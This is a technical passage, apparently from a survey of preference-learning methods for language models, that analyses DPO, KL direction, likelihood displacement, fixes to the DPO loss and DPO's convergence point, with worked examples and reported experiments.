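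If every answer has its own logit, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\text{Forward: }\;\eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\qquad\text{Reverse: }\;\eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\Big]$$

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and one bad one. The policy currently produces the bad answer most often, and produces A three times as often as B.

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer |
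|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Current policy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After a forward step of size 1 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| After a reverse step of size 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| After a forward step of size 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The reverse step removes much more probability from the bad answer than the forward step does, and gives most of it to A, already the more likely of the two good answers. This makes A about four times as likely as B, and its probability is above the target. After the forward step of size 1, A is about 2.5 times as likely as B, down from three times. With separate logits, both methods should eventually reach the target, but developers usually stop training before then.

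Tajwar and colleagues prove that reverse KL moves probability faster in certain cases like this one. Their comparison uses the same step size for both, which accounts for some of the difference, as the last row shows. Doubling the forward step removes just as much probability from the bad answer, but the difference in where that probability goes remains, and B ends up with 0.26 instead of 0.15.

Mode-seeking also doesn't fully explain why contrast helped when good answers were rare. The reverse step is proportional to $p(y)$, so it hardly changes an answer that the policy almost never produces. If B had started at 0.001, with the probability it lost moved to the bad answer, a forward step would have raised B's logit by about 0.49 and a reverse step by less than 0.01. The limit on what imitation can learn from the reference model's samples seems a better explanation for the far version of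 the bandit task.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL penalty also helps determine the target distribution, along with the reward and the reference model. When the penalty is weak, or several correct answers earn the same reward, the target is often already concentrated on a few answers. A policy can then lose variety by matching its target exactly, whichever direction of KL the developer uses.

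### What the lemmas prove

Three lemmas connect the training methods to these two kinds of behaviour, and they differ a lot in strength.

Lemma 6.1, which covers on-policy methods, follows from the derivation of DPO, where the KL divergence between the policy and the best policy for the reward is a reverse KL. This is exact for reinforcement learning, but the target policy is only as good as the reward model. The proof simply assumes that on-policy supervised methods such as RWR optimise the same objective.

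Lemma 6.3 covers offline supervised training. It assumes that every answer has a weight $F(x,y)$ of zero or more, and that each prompt has at least one answer with a positive weight. Training then minimises a forward KL divergence to the distribution

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,F(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,F(x,y')}$$

This target is a reweighted version of the reference model, which need not be the best policy for the reward.

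Lemma 6.2 covers contrastive updates, and it promises much less. It states that for any model there exists an appropriate dataset for which pushing down the rejected answers gives at least as large a margin as leaving them alone. To see why, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. In one small step, the push on the rejected answer changes the margin by an amount proportional to

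$$\|g_l\|^2-g_l\cdot g_w$$

The average of $g_l$ over rejected answers drawn from the policy is zero, so the second term disappears and the first remains positive. At least one rejected answer must therefore widen the margin. The lemma does not show that the rejected answers in a real dataset do so. A wider margin also does not mean that the policy is mode-seeking, that is, concentrating on its most likely good answers.

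In the stronger second part of the lemma, the push also makes the chosen answer more likely, provided that $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative on average. A small supervised step on the chosen answer makes the rejected answer more likely only when this product is positive. Supervised training made both answers more likely in the full-scale experiments, so the lemma's condition probably did not hold there.

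### Whether online and offline methods come down to likelihood

In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, fresh samples and the negative gradient each helped, and combining them worked best. The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling because they add no new information about what people prefer. Their labels come from a reward model trained on the original preference pairs.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared fitting a policy directly to preference labels with fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. They proved that both methods produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, DPO and reinforcement learning also produce the same policy if the available policies include the ideal solution.

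"Likelihood" in the title means the probability of the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model, which depends on both answers in each pair. The theorem therefore does not imply that DPO is equivalent to copying the chosen answers.

Another of their theorems does connect contrast with imitation. It concerns SPIN, a method that uses a demonstration as the chosen answer and a sample from the current policy as the rejected one. With a linear version of the loss, the expected update is exactly that of SFT, because

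$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Pushing down the model's own samples has no effect on the average update unless the negative gradient weights some samples differently from others, for example by quality.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on which Tajwar also worked, uses the same identity for tasks with right and wrong answers. The gradient of the log-probability of success depends only on successful answers. Subtracting an average over all the samples to reduce noise also pushes the failures down. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues had conjectured that the negative gradient might help by reducing noise.

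In practice, online training still did better. Swamy and colleagues used DPO both offline and online to train Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per post and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and online training kept a lead of 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data changed. Both runs had a negative gradient, so the result concerns the source of the pairs and is little evidence of whether pushing down rejected answers helps.

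Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules.

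This explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, which are much easier to write, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when the reward was overlap with a particular human-written summary, which makes judging harder because the judge needs to know that summary.

These are good tests, but other results make the explanation less certain. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against the related claim that a policy judges answers poorly because it must also be able to write them. Swamy and colleagues found that a much smaller reward model worked almost as well as a large one. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers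 brought no further improvement, and the judge needed to be more capable than the model it was training.

The equivalence also depends on what the models can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) tested this with GPT-2-large. Reinforcement learning did better when the reward model could represent the true reward but the policy was restricted, while DPO did better when the reward model was the weaker of the two.

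New preference labels add information. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified setting with Bradley–Terry preferences. With large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next round's comparisons more informative. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and that any method restricted to samples from the initial policy learns more slowly.

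Recent experiments mostly indicate that fresh data matter. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Both did much better than offline training. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, GRPO stayed ahead of offline DPO, though its lead shrank from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

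*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared DPO directly with supervised training. When EuroLLM-9B trained on answers from a different model, DPO still did better than supervised training, but it improved on the starting model by at most 1.7 points and often did not improve on it at all. When EuroLLM-9B trained on its own answers, DPO did better in 10 of 14 settings.

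## When contrast makes the preferred answer less likely

DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, whereas a small enough supervised step on that answer always makes it more likely. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B with DPO, the chosen answers became less likely even though the average reward rose. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it also goes down when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

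Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose one policy raises the chosen answer to 0.8 and lowers the rejected one to 0.05, while another lowers the chosen answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.001. With beta at 0.1, DPO's loss is 0.63 for the first policy and 0.52 for the second. The second policy does better on this loss even though it halves the chosen answer's probability and moves about 0.3 of the total probability to answers outside the pair.

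### The condition for a fall

As before, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters by $\eta\,(g_w-g_l)$, where $\eta$ combines the learning rate with DPO's weight. If the step is small, the log-probabilities change by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

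The difference between these changes is $\eta\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin between the answers grows. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever

$$g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$$

The inner product on the left is positive when making one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. It cannot exceed $\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|$, so the condition holds only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient, in which case the rejected answer also becomes less likely. For example, if $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the inner product is 2 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.3.

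If the inner product exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$ instead, both answers become more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats both cases as one problem, "gradient entanglement", and warns that the second can make an unsafe rejected answer more likely.

Neither can happen in a plain table of answers, where each answer has its own logit. There, $g_w-g_l$ is +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 for the rest, and the change in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to

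$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=1-p_w+p_l$$

This cannot be negative. In the earlier three-answer example it is 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a network trained on one prompt with one-token answers. If training changes only the output weights, which are separate for each token, the chosen answer never becomes less likely. It can therefore become less likely only if training changes parameters that the answers share.

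### Yes, No and Never

A language model turns the prompt into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and has an output vector for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose output vector points that way.

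Suppose that one coordinate of these vectors represents agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No is closer to agreement than Never is, so training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never start at 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, moving the embedding by 1 along this coordinate changes them to 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. Moving it by 2 instead gives 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002. No becomes more likely relative to Never, but its own probability falls because the probability of Yes rises so much.

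Razin and colleagues, who named likelihood displacement, observed this in real models. They prompted the models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

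| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

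The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the largest fall, in the last row, was harmless. Several smaller falls, however, moved probability to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to large datasets, long answers or limited model capacity, but none of these explains why it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers. The effect also appeared without the initial supervised training.

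### Training towards refusals

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to become less likely, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. The exact formula multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient. The score sets all these coefficients to one because most are positive in practice.

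To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm and ran DPO on groups of 512 with similar scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the less likely its chosen answers became, for all three models tested. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

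They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the chosen answers. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one.

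After DPO, the refusal rate on training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. Most pairs taught the model to make one refusal less likely than another, and much of the probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

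Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. That run used the ordinary DPO loss, which penalises rejected answers at full strength.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain likelihood displacement differently, through a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer shifts probability to whatever is already most likely. Luo and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, but squeezing is only one possible cause of displacement.

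The effect follows from the softmax function. As in the earlier three-answer example, pushing down the rejected answer raises the probability of the most likely answer the most. The table shows steps of size 1 on four answers with separate logits.

| | Likeliest answer | Another answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down the rejected answer only | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
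| After the full contrastive step | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.003 |

The rejected answer had a probability of less than 0.01 to lose, yet the most likely answer gained 0.10, mostly from the other two answers. *SPS* (2026) explains that the update barely affects the rejected token itself and mainly increases the total by which softmax divides every token's score.

The last row shows why Razin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. The half of the update that raises the chosen answer's probability cancels the squeeze. In the simple linear model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, it always does, so the chosen answer's probability cannot fall there. Squeezing could still matter in longer answers. Once the two texts diverge, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that never occur in the chosen answer, and nothing in the pair offsets the squeeze there.

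The two explanations also point to different kinds of harmful pair. Razin and colleagues attribute the harm to pairs whose answers resemble each other. In Ren and Sutherland's account, squeezing should be worst when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, which is common in offline data. They think this helps explain why on-policy DPO does better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, similarly attributes the problem to "easy" rejected answers and finds that DPO's weight often fails to shrink the push on them enough. Both explanations may be right, but on-policy data alone does not solve the problem, since the models in the refusal experiment had written both answers in every pair themselves.

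### When a fall does no harm

The chosen answer is only the better of two, so a policy that learns to write even better answers should give it less probability. The ideal policy in the derivation of DPO multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, so it lowers the probability of every answer whose reward is less than $\beta\log Z(x)$. This threshold is at least the reference model's average reward, and it approaches the highest available reward as $\beta$ shrinks. With a low $\beta$, even perfect training would therefore make many chosen answers less likely.

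In some experiments, the fall in likelihood was harmless. *AIPO* (2024) found that a variant of DPO improved over repeated rounds of training while the log-probabilities of both answers fell. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found that higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood tended to give more varied output and better results in unfamiliar situations. They identify two signs that likelihood has fallen too far: the model's few most likely next tokens start to lose combined probability, and the probability is spread less evenly among them.

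The harm from displacement also depends on the task. An open-ended request can have many good replies, so probability that leaves the chosen one may well go to another good one. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is harmful on a maths problem, which has few correct solutions.

### Repairs to the loss

Several repairs give the chosen answer more weight than the rejected one. If a step weights $g_w$ by $k$ times as much as $g_l$, the chosen answer falls only when

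$$g_w\cdot g_l>k\,\|g_w\|^2$$

In DPO, $k$ is 1, and a higher value makes a fall harder to produce.

**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

While the DPO-Positive penalty is active, $k$ is $1+\lambda$; otherwise the loss is ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues object that training can still reduce the DPO-Positive loss by lowering only the rejected answer's probability. In their small test with four possible answers per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen answers' probabilities from falling but did little to raise them.

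**DPO plus a likelihood term** adds the supervised loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. This makes $k = 1 + \alpha/w$, where $w$ is DPO's weight. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $k$ starts at 21 and rises as $w$ shrinks, so the combined loss is soon little more than supervised training. Some versions give the supervised term much less weight. *AIPO*, for example, divides it by the answer's length, which lowers the starting value of $k$ to 1.1 for a 200-token answer.

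*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) added a likelihood term to the DPO loss to train models on reasoning problems. In each round, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that had correct final answers with ones that didn't. The combined loss did better than both supervised training and standard DPO, and the paper describes the likelihood term as "crucial for performance".

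**Bounded-DPO**, the method Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much training can gain by pushing the rejected answer down. In the DPO loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the reference probability. The value of $k$ starts at 2 and reaches 11 once the rejected answer is a tenth as likely as it was. The push therefore fades as the answer becomes rare, as it did in the original unlikelihood training. The bound also means that the chosen answer's probability can at most halve if the loss on the pair never rises. In that case, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)$ cannot fall below its starting value, and the mixture can at most halve. This guarantee only covers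 training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

**MixDPO** changes the loss for only some pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two answers' ratings. They ran DPO on the pairs with large gaps, then supervised training on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.42%, against 9.37% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%.

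They chose this treatment because they expected pairs with similar ratings to cause likelihood displacement, but answers with similar ratings are not necessarily similar in content. In their data, answers with closer ratings tended to have more distant text embeddings. Supervised training on these pairs may have helped for some other reason.

**GAW-PO** weakens the push on individual tokens. A rejected answer to a maths problem may contain one wrong step and a lot of correct arithmetic, and DPO pushes down all of it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen answer, and with the average gradient over all chosen answers. They take the larger result as the token's score $s_t$ and give the token a weight of

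$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73 and are lowest for tokens whose suppression would most reduce the chosen answer's probability. This weighting applies the condition for a fall in that probability to each token separately.

With Olmo-3-7B, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for DPO, but its learning rate was five times DPO's, which may account for the difference. The more informative test used the same learning rate for both and varied beta. DPO did best at a beta of 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest score, 47.82. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 scored 45.73, and random weights scored 44.46. Roughly halving the weight on rejected tokens therefore prevented most of the collapse, and GAW-PO's choice of weights added about two points. That choice mattered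 most for code. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, GAW-PO scored 75.35 and equal weights scored 62.40.

### An anchor for contrast

DPO-Positive and the likelihood term have given mixed results, while Bounded-DPO did better than DPO in all three of its tests. The table's results for the Qwen models come from Cho and colleagues, and those for Llama come from Pang and colleagues. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

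| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 9.37 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 4.53 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 4.25 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | not tested |

Cho and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. On AlpacaEval, both losses designed to protect the chosen answer scored less than half as well as DPO. This fits the idea that a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood often does no harm in open-ended writing, but the settings may also explain the low scores. Pang and colleagues used a beta of 0.01. At that value, a likelihood term with a coefficient of 1 pulls on the chosen answer 200 times as strongly as DPO does, unless the term is divided by length.

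Supervised training alone did far worse than the repairs when Pang and colleagues tried it, which suggests that the repairs didn't work only by bringing back supervision. Training on all of UltraFeedback's chosen answers lowered Llama-3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.73% to 0.27%. With Mistral-7B, it raised the score from 2.39% to 2.86%, while DPO reached 5.14%. MixDPO also got worse as more pairs went to supervised training. When about half the pairs were used this way, its score with Llama fell to 3.80%, well below DPO's.

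These results suggest that contrast is useful but sometimes needs an added safeguard to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely along with the rejected one. A supervised term or a weaker contrastive signal can prevent this. The refusal experiment shows that careful selection of pairs can make such safeguards unnecessary.

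## What DPO converges to, and when it reduces to supervised training

One gradient step shows which way DPO pushes a model, but not where training converges. Pan and colleagues derived the point of convergence from the distribution of the preference data. They concluded that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the outcome, and that in one setting DPO is equivalent to supervised training on the chosen answers. The algebra supports part of this, but some of the conclusions depend on assumptions that ordinary preference training violates.

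### The optimum

Rafailov and colleagues assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pan and colleagues instead assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen answer in each pair comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answer comes independently from a distribution $\pi_l$.

They find the minimum of the loss with a functional derivative, but comparing two answers at a time gives the same result more simply. Take any two answers, $a$ and $b$. Pairs that prefer $a$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs that prefer $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. If $m$ is the margin $\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)$, these pairs contribute

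$$-\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. This is smallest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of the pairs that prefer $a$, which means

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Setting every implicit reward to $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant achieves this for all pairs of answers at once. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward then gives Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues:

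$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore behaves like reinforcement learning with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. The reward is high for answers that are much more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Supervised training on the same data converges to $\pi_w$, whatever the rejected answers are. The two methods have the same optimum if beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancel.

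The independence assumption fails in most preference datasets, because a judge compares two answers and picks one, so the chosen answer depends on its rival. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, which judges always compare with each other, and the better one wins 88% of the time. DPO's true optimum has a margin of 2, the reward lead that matches an 88% win rate. The formula uses only the overall frequencies, 0.88 and 0.12 among the chosen answers and the reverse among the rejected ones, and gives a margin of 4. If the two answers start with equal probabilities and beta is 1, the better answer has a probability of 0.88 at the true optimum and 0.98 under the formula. The formula suits datasets like the one Xu and colleagues built, where one model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones.

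### When the rejected answers matter

Pan and colleagues argue that changing the rejected answers often makes little difference. For answers that are rare among the chosen ones, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to zero and remains so if $\pi_l$ changes somewhat, so the policy avoids those answers either way.

Suppose that a prompt has four possible answers, which the reference model produces equally often. Among the chosen answers, 60% are A, 38% are B, and the two poor answers, C and D, make up 1% each. Among the rejected answers, 20% are A, 30% are B, and the remaining 50% are split between C and D. The table shows the optimum for three such splits, with beta set to 1.

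| Share of C and D among rejected answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.499 and 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Moving rejected answers from C to D barely changes the outcome as long as both remain common. But when D almost vanishes from the rejected answers, it receives 70% of the probability, even though only one chosen answer in a hundred was D. This happens because D is ten times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, while A is only three times as common. With beta at 0.1, D would receive almost all the probability. The argument therefore holds only if each kind of poor answer is rare among the chosen answers and much more common among the rejected ones.

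The rejected answers also matter if they resemble the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that if the two distributions are identical, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy stays at the reference model.

There is even a case in which the rejected answers do all the work. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the rejected distribution that leads DPO to a given target policy $\pi^*$ when the chosen answers come from the reference model:

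$$\pi_l\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\beta}}{(\pi^*)^{\beta}}$$

The model already writes answers like those chosen ones on average, so supervised training on them would teach it nothing, and everything it learns from DPO comes from the rejected answers.

### Whether chosen quality sets a ceiling

Pan and colleagues also read their formula as showing that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. Their example is the case where beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, which makes the optimum $\pi_w$. They add that it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones.

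The ceiling no longer holds at the values of beta that developers use. Suppose that a prompt has a better answer and a worse one. The better answer makes up 60% of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones, and the reference model gives it half the time. The DPO optimum then favours the better answer by odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. When beta is 1, the better answer has a probability of 0.60, the same as supervised training on the chosen answers would give it. The probability rises to 0.69 when beta is 0.5 and to 0.98 when beta is 0.1, where the odds are about 58 to 1.

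The formula does imply a limit, but it is much higher than the average chosen answer. An answer that appears only among the rejected answers gets zero probability, so in this idealised setting the policy can't learn to prefer anything better than the best chosen answer. A low beta also magnifies errors. If two answers are equally good but chance splits the chosen answers 52 to 48, the optimum gives the one chosen more often a probability of 0.69 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.94 at 0.03. Experiments are needed to show whether real models surpass their data in this way, because the formula doesn't describe partial training or how a network generalises.

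### Answers outside the dataset

Pan and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a good answer that never appears in a preference pair. They conclude that a dataset must cover good answers, because DPO cannot promote ones that are missing.

The proof treats the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each answer as a separate quantity that training adjusts directly, so the log-ratios of missing answers, which don't affect the loss, stay fixed. But the log-ratios can't all change independently, because probabilities must sum to one. If training raised a chosen answer from 0.20 to 0.22 and lowered a rejected one from 0.30 to 0.27, the total would fall to 0.99 unless other answers gained. In the earlier three-answer example, the answer outside the pair rose from 0.500 to 0.502 after one weighted step.

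Shared parameters have a much larger effect. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes the log-probability of any other answer $y$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot(g_w-g_l)$$

which can be positive or negative. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability went to "Yes", which was in no pair. The theorem is therefore false of language models if we take it literally. A weaker version survives, in which missing answers do move, but only as a side effect of training on other answers, and nothing in the data ensures that the good ones gain.

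Even with a separate parameter for each answer, a finite dataset may not determine which policy DPO converges to. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, considered a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair. The loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Any policy that gives the rejected answers zero probability and the chosen answers nonzero probability reaches the minimum, even if it puts nearly all its probability on answers that are not in the dataset. Beta can slow the approach to such a policy, but it doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

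Theorem 4.3 has the same gap. If a prompt has a single pair, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is infinite for the chosen answer, zero for the rejected answer and undefined (0/0) for every other answer. The formula describes a dataset with many overlapping comparisons for each prompt, while real datasets often have only one comparison per prompt. Fisch and colleagues propose training the implicit rewards to match the scores of an explicit reward model, which gives the margins finite targets. This worked about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

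The optimum also assumes that the model can represent any policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when it can't. Answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore lowers that of B, the best answer. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the probability of A, even with correct labels and unlimited data. With beta at 1, the probabilities go from one third each to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

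Supervised training on the same chosen answers would lower B even further, to about 0.04, because it has the same restricted model and the same lopsided comparisons, so contrast doesn't cause this failure. But Gopalan and colleagues show that when the model can't fit the true rewards, DPO's result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

### Rejected answers from the current model

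The setting in which DPO comes close to supervised training is an online one. The chosen answers come from a fixed distribution $\pi_w$, for example from human writers or a stronger model, and the policy itself writes a fresh rejected answer at each step. Let $g(y)$ stand for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $m$ for $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The average update follows

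$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)\big]$$

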